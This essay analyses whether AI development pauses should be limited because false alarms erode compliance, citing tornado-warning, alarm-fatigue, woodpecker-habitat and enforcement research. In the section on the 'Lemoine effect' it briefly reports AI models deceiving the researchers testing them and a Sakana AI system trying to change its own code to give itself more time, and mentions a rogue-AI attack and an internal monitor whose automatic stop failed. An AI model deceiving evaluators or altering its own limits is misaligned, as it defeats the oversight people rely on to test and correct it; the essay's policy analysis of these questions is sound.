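One defender of the AI safety movement searched for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since failed. None of the people accusing the movement of false alarms had cited one. An appeal on Twitter didn't turn up a clear case either, though fewer than 10,000 people saw it and the defender's followers were mostly sympathetic. Several of the usual examples were also weak. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it feared misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans within five to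 20 years, so his prediction can't fail before 2043. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster.

The search did find some proposed rules that now look too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended heavy safeguards for models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, including a commitment to pause any model that its developer couldn't prove trustworthy. Developers had already released models above that threshold. The defender fairly replies that proposing a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster. This is a good defence of the people who made the proposal, but an authority that ordered pauses at that level would still have stopped work on harmless models and lost trust each time. The defender also concedes that if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the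 movement cried wolf.

The claim that warnings are self-serving is a reason to have independent reviewers decide on pauses, but it has little bearing on how many they should order. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before it called for a slowdown. Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Even a self-interested warning can be true. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the campaign group's director, Evan Greer, rejects industry self-regulation but still wants urgent action on the danger.

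### Pausing until a safety bar is met

Another way to preserve trust is to make each pause less disruptive and easier to defend. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the company's August announcement that "pacing the frontier" should mean developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

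Toner's argument is about how long a pause should last, but it also bears on how many pauses an authority can justify. If work can resume as soon as it meets the required standard, C may fall. If the pause leaves security better than before, people may be slower to call it pointless even when the suspicion was wrong, so K may fall too. Halving both in the earlier example, to C = 2.5 and K = 5, lowers the threshold from 13.6% to 7.1%.

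OpenAI's August halt on work with Astra followed roughly this pattern, and the company moved safety work to the more secure systems first. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies could accept the same rule and still act differently, because each judged for itself whether it had met it. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

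Shared bars don't exist yet. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until they do. But Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown points out that Pachocki's essay gives no numerical trigger for a pause, no duration and no negotiated means of enforcement.

A safety bar could also lead to more pauses. *We're Not Ready* describes a pause that ends once it is clear how to advance a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and starts again before anyone goes beyond that point. It says that decades of pauses and small advances might be the right policy. If the pauses were planned checkpoints, they wouldn't be false alarms, because nobody would be claiming to have found a danger, but they could still exhaust the patience of developers and governments.

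### Where the two cases part

Both sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about what to put into it, or about what it leaves out:

- The size of K is the most direct disagreement. In the example, a false alarm that lowers later compliance by five percentage points leaves the pause worthwhile, and one that lowers it by ten does not. Evidence from other fields doesn't all favour rationing, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), on tornado warnings, concludes that fears of public complacency may be overblown.
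- Evasion could make later pauses less effective even if nobody openly disobeys. Rationers expect developers to hide results or move their training if pauses become frequent. Defenders of unlimited pausing can reply that one expensive pause may be enough to make a developer cheat, in which case rationing the rest gains little.
- Backlash may come suddenly. A government could tolerate nine false alarms and abolish the regime after the tenth. If each false alarm had a 5% chance of ending a regime whose later pauses were worth 200 units, K would average 10, but a badly timed pause just before an election could cost far more.
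- Abuse would undermine the whole calculation, which takes p to be an honest estimate. A country that could trigger pauses against a rival would have a reason to exaggerate. Rationing would limit how often it could do so, but the country might also use up the available pauses on purpose.

They also disagree about whether limits can prevent these problems without leaving the regime unable to pause when it should. The formula supports a higher threshold for pausing, not a fixed number of pauses, so the earlier objection to caps still holds. With K at 10 and M at zero, acting on an alarm with a 40% chance of being true is better than ignoring it by 29 units, but a cap of three would forbid that pause if it were the fourth.

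Supporters of a cap therefore have to argue that the authority won't apply the higher threshold on its own. That is plausible, because officials may fear being blamed for a missed disaster much more than for an unnecessary pause. If so, they would pause too often, and an outside limit could correct this as long as it still allowed a pause for the 40% alarm.

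## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Fear of a cry-wolf effect is a good reason to ration pauses only if false alarms make people less willing to obey the next pause. Nobody has measured this for AI, because no authority has yet ordered a series of pauses. The best-studied case is tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false, but researchers still disagree about whether false alarms stop people from taking shelter.

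### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect by comparing casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they calculated the share over different areas and periods.

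They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. This suggests that the Weather Service could not have saved lives by catching more tornadoes and issuing more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms and missing more tornadoes. People who want to ration pauses can cite the extra deaths as evidence of a cry-wolf effect, but the same work gives them no reason to think a higher threshold for warnings would have helped.

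Casualties are only indirect evidence, because Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households in 17 counties, each within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The published coefficients imply that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about 18% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance of acting to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

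Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and they urged readers to treat it with caution. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview, and nearly a third of the interviewees were over 65. A bigger problem is that everyone in a county was assigned the same false-alarm ratio, so the study compares 17 places rather than 804 people. The events ranged from false alarms in Tulsa and Denver to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Mississippi, but the model didn't account for tornado strength. People have more reason to shelter from a violent tornado than from a storm that produces no tornado. And because each county's ratio included the year of the event, an event that was a false alarm raised its own county's ratio. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect could therefore be due to differences between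 the storms rather than to earlier false alarms.

The interviewees also had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% put their frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale, although the actual ratio was above 50% in most areas. This isn't very surprising, since nobody officially tells the public when a warning proves false. After adjustment for other factors, a county's actual ratio predicted whether its residents acted, but their beliefs about how common false alarms were did not. The actual ratio didn't predict those beliefs either. People may learn from experience without keeping count, but some unmeasured difference between the counties would produce the same pattern.

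*Cry Wolf Effect?* reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, which also found no correlation between the actual false alarm ratio and people's impressions of it. But this time neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings a county had received predicted protective action. If anything, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

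Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from a large regional survey. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. A comparison with official records of warnings and tornadoes showed that these impressions partly reflected real errors. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust, so an authority that avoids false alarms by ignoring more real dangers may still lose trust.

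| Study | False alarms | Response | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | What people said they did in a recent event | Less action where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Same | No effect |
| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | Actual ratio | Protective action, from surveys | No effect |
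| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | Perceived ratio | Same | More action among people who perceive more false alarms |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | What people said they would do | Less action, because of lower trust |

Some of these results look contradictory only because the researchers measured different things. People's beliefs about how many false alarms there have been don't closely match the actual number, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. But these differences in measurement don't explain why the actual false-alarm ratio predicted action in 17 counties across the country and not in the southeast. Places with many false alarms also differ in income, background risk and willingness to take chances, and a regression may not control for all of these differences.

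Most of the comparisons are also between places where false alarms are common and places where they are even more common, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to an authority that has just issued its first two or three false alarms.

### Experiments with false alarms

An experiment avoids the differences between places by assigning people to good or bad forecasts. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) did this in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, with 2,000 UK residents who played a game of ten rounds. Each round was a season that might bring extreme weather. Players started each season with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather was extreme and they had not bought protection. They saw a forecast giving the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated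 the most they would pay for protection.

In the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and another received forecasts that often understated it. False alarms made up 48% of the seasons for the group with exaggerated forecasts, compared with 13% for the group with accurate ones. In the tenth round everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups came from their earlier experience. The average offers, in points, were:

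| Forecasts in rounds 1 to 9 | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

So there was a small cry-wolf effect. About 58% of the warnings in the false-alarm group had been false, compared with about 25% in the accurate group, and this reduced what people would pay after a new warning by less than 8%. The difference amounts to about three extra false alarms over nine rounds, so each one reduced what people would pay by roughly 2.5%. If developers reacted similarly, a false alarm would reduce the 200 units of future value in the earlier example by about 5, which is far too little to rule out pausing on a flag that is right 15.5% of the time. But a company that has lost weeks of work may react more strongly than somebody playing for £5.

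Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues found that players who had experienced many missed alarms paid more for protection, whether or not they received a warning. They had expected missed alarms to weaken people's response to warnings, in line with the survey by Ripberger and colleagues. The players' losses may have made them more cautious even if they trusted the forecasts less. After a missed danger in AI, people might likewise support more pauses while trusting the authority that orders them less.

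LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads overnight. They incurred a large penalty if they left the roads untreated on a freezing night. A decision aid gave them recommendations, some of which were false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on whether they followed the advice. The experiment had 354 participants, and LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect they found as significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. An authority that cuts its false alarms by a few percentage points may therefore see no improvement in compliance.

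The timing of errors may matter too. In earlier work cited by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people who first received very inaccurate forecasts kept distrusting them even after the forecasts improved. If the same is true of pauses, an authority should be most careful with its first few, when its tests are also likely to be least reliable.

### When there are simply too many alarms

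Intensive care units are the standard example of alarm fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of the alarms there are false or clinically unimportant. A nurse on duty reacts to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient, which takes 35% of the nurse's working time.

In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action. This is close to observing alarm fatigue directly, but nurses whose patients set off many alarms are also busier, which could explain some of the delay. An experienced nurse may also have good reason to think the next alarm from the same monitor can wait.

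Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied fatigue on a much larger scale. They used location signals from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population, to track movement in the minutes around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first when an alert sounded, but their response was much weaker by the last three months.

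The researchers tested several harmless explanations for this decline. The phones' altitude readings showed that people were also going underground less, so a switch from distant shelters to basements does not explain it. The response fell just as much among people who were on the move or at least 100 metres from home, so the decline was not just a result of people sheltering at home behind two walls, as the government advised. The response also faded where alerts were more accurate, so people were not just learning to ignore inaccurate ones. It faded fastest where people had recently spent a long time under alert, which suggests fatigue.

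Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the public's response to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties. They also estimate that 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start. Better tests for dangerous AI would not solve this kind of problem, because people can tire of alerts even when the alerts are accurate.

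A regime that orders three or four pauses a year is unlikely to cause fatigue on this scale. The staff who watch automatic monitors inside AI companies are most at risk, because they may receive alerts every day. Press accounts blamed OpenAI's slow reaction to its monitor in September 2026 on the failed automatic stop, though fatigue would be an obvious possible cause.

### Two costly halts

A pause in training can delay a company by weeks, much longer than the minutes it takes to shelter from a tornado, so a closer comparison is with expensive precautions that authorities took before they knew whether the danger was real.

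In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine while they investigated rare but dangerous blood clots. They lifted the pause later that month, after concluding the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and added a warning about the clots. This was a provisional pause but not a false alarm, because the review found a plausible link between the vaccine and the clots. The case therefore shows how people react to a justified pause that ends with the product back in use.

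Surveys after the pause showed less confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, while research on whether people became warier of Covid vaccines in general gave mixed results. Vaccination before and after the pause is hard to compare because the people keenest to have a vaccine had already had one and demand was starting to fall. If most of the damage did fall on that one product, a pause authority would have less to worry about than the developer it pauses. Customers might avoid an AI model even after reviewers had cleared it, especially if a rival's model would do the same job, just as people could choose another vaccine.

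Israel's partial mobilisation in May 1973 is more often cited as a false alarm with terrible consequences. Israel called up some of its reserves because it feared an attack by Egypt and Syria, but no attack came. When the two countries massed their forces again that October, Israel did not order a general call-up until the morning of the day they attacked.

One explanation is that the expense of the May mobilisation made Israel's leaders reluctant to mobilise again. The episode also led them to give more weight to the advice of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. He had thought war unlikely in May, and events seemed to prove him right, but in October he was wrong. Or the May mobilisation may have made little difference. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and the official inquiry put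 much of the blame on the intelligence service's stubborn attachment to this theory. Egypt may also have planned to attack in May and then postponed the attack, in which case the alarm was not strictly false.

One case can't settle which explanation is right. The explanation about Zeira should worry a pause authority most, because it doesn't require anyone to become complacent about the danger. A false alarm makes whoever argued against it look wise, even if they argue against every alarm. In the earlier example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading the evidence would be right about 84.5% of the time.

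### Who would have to respond to a pause

A pause order depends on far fewer people than a tornado warning, which works only if thousands of households act on it. Those people are mainly the evaluators who report a worrying result, the officials who decide how to respond, and the managers and engineers who stop the work. The public's reaction matters less, except when it affects how people vote.

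Unlike the public in the tornado studies, these people would know how each pause had turned out, so their impressions of the false-alarm ratio should be much closer to the truth. Developers would also lose money every time. Both differences suggest a stronger cry-wolf effect than the one in the surveys. But a law could require developers to obey a pause, whereas households are free to ignore a siren. Under such a law, officials might hesitate to order pauses and developers might argue over every order, while open refusal might be fairly rare.

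Evaluators might also stop raising alarms, which wouldn't show up in any measure of compliance. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens. In one study, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn society, on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

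AI researchers had the same fear. A group of 500 worried more about being criticised for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than of a likely, milder one, although the study presented both as equally important to prepare for. Their fear seems justified, because people, even judges and lawyers, considered a warning less reasonable when the danger didn't materialise. These findings all come from imagined situations, and fear of criticism may deter professional evaluators less, since their job is to report bad results. But if the effect is real, an authority's false-alarm ratio might improve after a few embarrassing pauses only because its evaluators had stopped reporting anything they weren't sure of.

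### Have people already stopped listening to warnings about AI?

In *The Lemoine Effect*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that weak early alarms teach people to dismiss later ones, and they think that people have largely stopped listening. They list incidents that, in their view, should have worried people more. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a research system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people used to say such events would serve as warning signs, but the world did nothing.

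They admit that the incidents were small and that the models involved were not capable of serious harm. People may have ignored the incidents for that reason, and not because of earlier false alarms. The response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against the idea that early alarms make later ones useless. People had been warning about rogue AI for years, and OpenAI still halted a large part of its work when it happened. But OpenAI was responding to a real attack. A provisional pause depends on evidence such as a bad test result, before anyone has been harmed, and the Lemoine effect could still be strong for evidence of that kind.

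Leading US developers met a different kind of distrust in September 2026, when four of them came out in support of a possible pause in a single weekend. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that critics pointed to Anthropic's planned share sale and to financial and personal ties between the companies and some of the organisations that might act as independent evaluators. Trump administration officials suspected that the leading developers wanted regulation that would protect their lead, and many businesses preferred cheaper open models.

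None of these complaints is about a warning that proved false. The closest complaint is that some safety research lacks substance and focuses too much on the end of the world. Such distrust is a reason to have independent reviewers, not to limit the number of pauses. Olson's report covers investors, executives and officials, but not the wider public.

### What limits the damage

The best evidence supports stating the probability of danger. When LeClerc and Joslyn added probabilities to their forecasts, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. In the ten-round game, the stated probability had a much larger effect on what people would pay than their past experience of false alarms did. In one study by Caviola and colleagues, people blamed someone less for a warning that had not come true if that person had said how likely the danger was.

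Probabilities can also give people a reason not to act. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compares ordinary warnings, which outline an area on a map, with versions that also state the chance of a tornado. People understood and trusted the versions with probabilities more, although colour-coding caused misunderstandings. But when the warned area included places with only a 10% chance, people who saw the probabilities made fewer correct decisions to shelter at the low end of the range. They did better overall when the area included only places with a chance of at least about 30%. Similarly, developers might trust a pause authority more if it announces a 10% chance of danger, but still say that 10% is too low to justify stopping. If the authority intends to pause development at probabilities that low, it needs the power to make developers comply.

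Graded alerts would partly address this problem. In interviews for the same research, people who had experienced tornadoes said they would not shelter at a 10% chance, but they would look for more information and pass the warning on. An AI regime could likewise respond to a weak warning with extra tests or tighter access to the model, and stop the training run only if the suspicion grew stronger. Fewer full pauses would then turn out to be false alarms, but a dangerous model would continue training in the meantime.

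Adding a short delay to automatic monitors can greatly reduce the number of alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 recorded alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but staff would also have been alerted 30 seconds later when a baby was in real trouble. Training staff seems to help less. When intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose only from 38.9% to 46.9% (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*).

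Explaining false alarms could plausibly help, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that had no justification, and some of them said that forecasters had lied. A published explanation might persuade some people in the second group that a warning had been reasonable. But how people in the survey understood false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action, so it offers little evidence that explanations would keep people responding. Explanations may matter more to developers, who would have the expertise to check them.

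Fatigue may also be partly reversible. On days when the Ukrainian government sent special nationwide alerts about Russian operations, people responded nearly twice as strongly to ordinary air-raid alerts. Van Dijcke takes this as a sign that fatigue is not inevitable, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). But the government presumably sent these alerts when it expected unusual danger, so people may have been reacting to the danger as much as to the message.

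## Whether repeated pauses lead developers to evade the rules

A developer that expects more pauses may change its behaviour before anyone orders one, whereas the cry-wolf effect concerns what people do after an alarm. The developer might, for example, run fewer tests to avoid results that could trigger a pause. Some of these changes would break the rules, but an authority couldn't punish those that were legal.

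With no series of compulsory AI pauses to study, the best evidence about this kind of anticipation comes from pine forests in North Carolina.

### Landowners and the red-cockaded woodpecker

The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of any that live on their land. Under federal guidelines from 1985, leaving enough timber standing for one colony could cost an owner roughly $30,000 to $200,000 at mid-1990s prices. But an owner with suitable trees and no woodpeckers could log freely. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners cut their trees early to keep the birds away.

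In their model, an owner who cuts early loses some value, E, because the trees haven't reached their best age. An owner who waits risks a larger loss, R, if the birds arrive (with probability a) and officials find them (with probability d). Cutting early pays when

a × d × R > E

Better detection therefore leads to more early cutting. It also reduces lawbreaking, such as secretly killing the birds, because it makes punishment more likely. Similarly, an AI authority with better tests would catch more cheats, but it could also give developers more reason to avoid the tests legally.

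Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots from 1984–85 and 1989–90, and counted the known woodpecker colonies near each plot. Owners cut 385 of the plots between the surveys. After adjustment for timber value, tree species and other factors, an owner had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance in the area with the most colonies. Owners there also cut their trees at an age 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners with few colonies nearby did.

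Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, rather than everyone making small ones. If one owner in ten cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would fall by three years. They estimate that the lost forest could have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. They couldn't tell whether the law had reduced the total habitat, because it also protected forest where the birds already lived. A pause regime could likewise do more good than harm even if some developers evaded it.

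Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found more cutting near places where woodpeckers lived or where owners believed they did. But Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft follow-up covering 530 landowners from 1993 to 1997, found much weaker evidence of early cutting. It appeared in simple regressions but not in the regressions better suited to such data, which accounted for stands that had not yet been cut.

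They suggest that the later survey may have missed a real effect because it had less detail about the timber. They also suggest that owners may have had less reason to cut, because officials had relaxed enforcement and in 1995 had introduced Safe Harbor, a programme that spares owners further restrictions if they protect an agreed number of birds. Another possible explanation is that the later survey left out timber companies. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, had found that industrial owners, but not other private owners, responded to the risk of restrictions.

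Safe Harbor didn't end the practice everywhere. Landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began felling mature pines when federal officials told residents that they had found woodpeckers nearby and were mapping habitat to protect, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

These studies are good evidence that people act to avoid an expensive restriction before it arrives, but weak evidence about how they respond to repeated short ones, because each owner feared a single lasting restriction.

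### Testing and reporting less

If failed tests trigger pauses, developers have a reason to test less, and Alaga and Schuett expect that some would skip tests to release their models sooner. Developers might also withhold bad results or aim to pass the tests without making their models safer. Alaga and Schuett propose that outside auditors run the tests, partly for this reason.

Alaga and Schuett also argue that, because pauses are expensive, developers have an incentive to avoid them by investing more in safety. If one developer's failure stops everyone, developers also have an incentive to share what they learn, since each needs its rivals' models to pass. Alaga and Schuett admit that there is no empirical evidence yet for these benefits.

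False alarms weaken the incentive to make models safer, because a developer can't prevent them that way. The test in the earlier example flagged 116 models out of 1,000. It would still flag 100 if every model were harmless, so making them all harmless would prevent only about 14% of pauses, while not testing would prevent all of them. With the stricter test, making every model harmless would cut flags from about 32 to 20, or by 37%. This is a reason to reduce false alarms even if they make nobody complacent about danger, although the stricter test also misses more of the dangerous models.

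### Rushing work ahead of a halt

Suppose a 14-day pause would cost a developer $10 million a day, or $140 million in total, and the developer sees a 30% chance of a pause next month. Its expected loss is $42 million, so it would gain by spending up to that much to finish its work first. These figures are hypothetical, but a similar rush has happened. Lueck and Michael report that after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months.

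A rush before a pause could make AI development more dangerous, because developers short of time may cut back on precautions. An authority could prevent the rush by giving no warning, but developers would then have less chance to challenge the evidence for the pause or shut down their work in an orderly way.

Developers may also prepare for the end of a restriction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that limits the computing power used for training and expires on a fixed date unless its members extend it. Developers confident that it would lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. Finke says the treaty might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

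Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who keep improving their algorithms during a pause could make a sudden leap in capability afterwards. This matters for provisional pauses if developers know when the pauses must end, as they would under a cap on renewals. A two-week pause may be too short for much algorithmic improvement. But if pauses were frequent, a developer could plan for them and keep permitted research ready, so that each pause delayed it less than the authority intended.

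### Moving work outside the regime

A developer could evade a pause by moving its work to a country outside the regime or to projects too small for the rules to cover. It might not need to move its work at all if the rules cover only public release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, lists unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, among the main challenges. It recommends regulating models from early development onwards, not just when a company wants to sell them.

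Moving a large training run takes time and money. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier AI data centre so far took about four months. No developer would build one abroad to escape a single two-week pause, though it might if it expected pauses to recur for years. If moving cost $400 million and each pause cost $140 million, avoiding three pauses a year would cover the cost of moving within a year, but avoiding only one would not.

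The best argument that the number of pauses matters in itself is that evasion, such as relocating, can have a high initial cost. Each further pause that a developer avoids makes that cost easier to recover. A developer that has moved also has little reason to return when pauses become rarer, so an authority might not be able to bring it back by pausing less often.

### Withdrawing voluntary commitments

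A company that has promised to pause can withdraw the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training an AI system if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards, Futurism reports. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

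Anthropic changed its policy openly and no law required the pledge, so this wasn't evasion. It also wasn't a response to a series of compulsory pauses, because there had been none. The change shows that the prospect of falling behind can be enough to make a company weaken its promise. Repeated pauses would make such promises harder to keep, especially if competitors didn't pause. But OpenAI paused several times later that year and said it expected to do so again, so repetition doesn't always stop companies from pausing voluntarily.

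Anthropic still supported pausing in principle. A few months later, it said a meaningful pause would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions. Such a pause would remove much of the competitive reason to withdraw, though each developer would still have a reason to cheat if it thought nobody would notice.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an authority orders four 14-day pauses in a year, at the same illustrative cost of $10 million a day. Obeying them all costs the developer $560 million. If it has a 50% chance of being caught evading them, the penalty must exceed $560 million ÷ 0.5, or $1.12 billion, to make evasion unprofitable.

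| Pauses per year | Cost of obeying | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 million | $280 million |
| 2 | $280 million | $560 million |
| 4 | $560 million | $1.12 billion |
| 8 | $1.12 billion | $2.24 billion |

The penalty needed to deter evasion grows in proportion to the number of pauses, but legal limits on fines usually don't. The EU's AI Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose AI models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit is $600 million. That would deter evasion of two pauses a year but not three. With four, the authority would have to catch evasion more than 93% of the time for the fine to deter it. The Act doesn't set up a regime of repeated pauses, so this is only a comparison of scale.

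The figures in the table apply if the authority either misses the developer's violations for the whole year or catches them and imposes a single fine. If each evaded pause instead carried a separate 50% risk of discovery, the developer would have about a 94% chance of being caught at least once in four pauses. A single fine of $597 million would then be enough, just within the EU limit. But whatever hides one violation will probably hide the next, so the fine needed may be closer to $1.12 billion.

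An authority could avoid much of this problem by imposing a separate fine for each evaded pause. With a 50% chance of detection each time, the fine would have to exceed $280 million per violation, no matter how many pauses there were. The total would grow with the number of violations, so this would work only if the law set no annual limit on total fines.

Fines have other weaknesses. A developer may value a lead over its rivals at far more than $10 million a day, or expect sales of the finished model to cover any fine. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers who have agreed by contract to pause could break the contract and pay the penalty. They suggest large penalties tied to revenue, and say cloud providers could cut off computing power during a pause. Fines also don't deter legal behavior, such as rushing work or running fewer optional tests.

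### What inspectors could detect

The penalty needed to deter evasion depends heavily on the chance of detection. For four pauses a year, it is about $620 million if the authority catches 90% of evaders and $5.6 billion if it catches 10%.

The chance of detecting evasion depends partly on the kind of work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says that large experiments are easier to detect because they need more computing power. Small ones may be impossible to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took little computing power to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips of the size needed for that work. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail on a larger scale, so developers would still need large experiments to test them.

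Scher lists 28 ways governments might check that developers and states were obeying limits on AI research. At known companies, full-time auditors could watch for violations, as resident inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated systems could review code, and authorities could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher warns that some of the methods are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

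These methods would probably work best against the companies a pause regime would deal with most often. Inspectors know where these companies are, and Scher describes the companies as generally law-abiding. He estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, so monitoring them is at least conceivable. Secret government projects are harder to find, and AI systems that do research could make evasion harder to detect because they are easy to copy.

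Scher is writing about long-term bans, but inspectors would have less time to catch violations during a 14-day pause. They would therefore need access before the pause began, and each company would need to keep records for them to check afterwards. Anthropic's remark, reported by Futurism, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" suggests that regulators shouldn't assume a high detection rate before they have tested how well inspections work.

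### Is the number of pauses really the cause?

Defenders of unlimited pausing can reply that developers evade rules when they expect to get away with it or think the process is unfair, and that the number of pauses matters much less. A developer might obey six pauses if inspectors were on site and its rivals had also stopped, but evade the first if neither was true. If so, limiting the number of pauses would do little to prevent evasion.

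Alaga and Schuett give this reply some support. They think developers may accept the risk of pauses only if they trust the auditor, the tests are fairly objective and their main competitors take part. The woodpecker research also suggests that the terms of a restriction matter. In the follow-up survey, owners who collected fallen pine needles to sell as mulch, which they can keep doing when woodpeckers are present, showed no sign of cutting their trees early near the birds and may even have waited longer. Similarly, a developer that could continue safe work during a pause might have less reason to avoid one.

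The effects of trust and repetition are hard to separate, because repeated false alarms may destroy trust in the process. Good detection doesn't fully solve the problem, because in Lueck and Michael's model it makes legal avoidance more attractive, as would more pauses.

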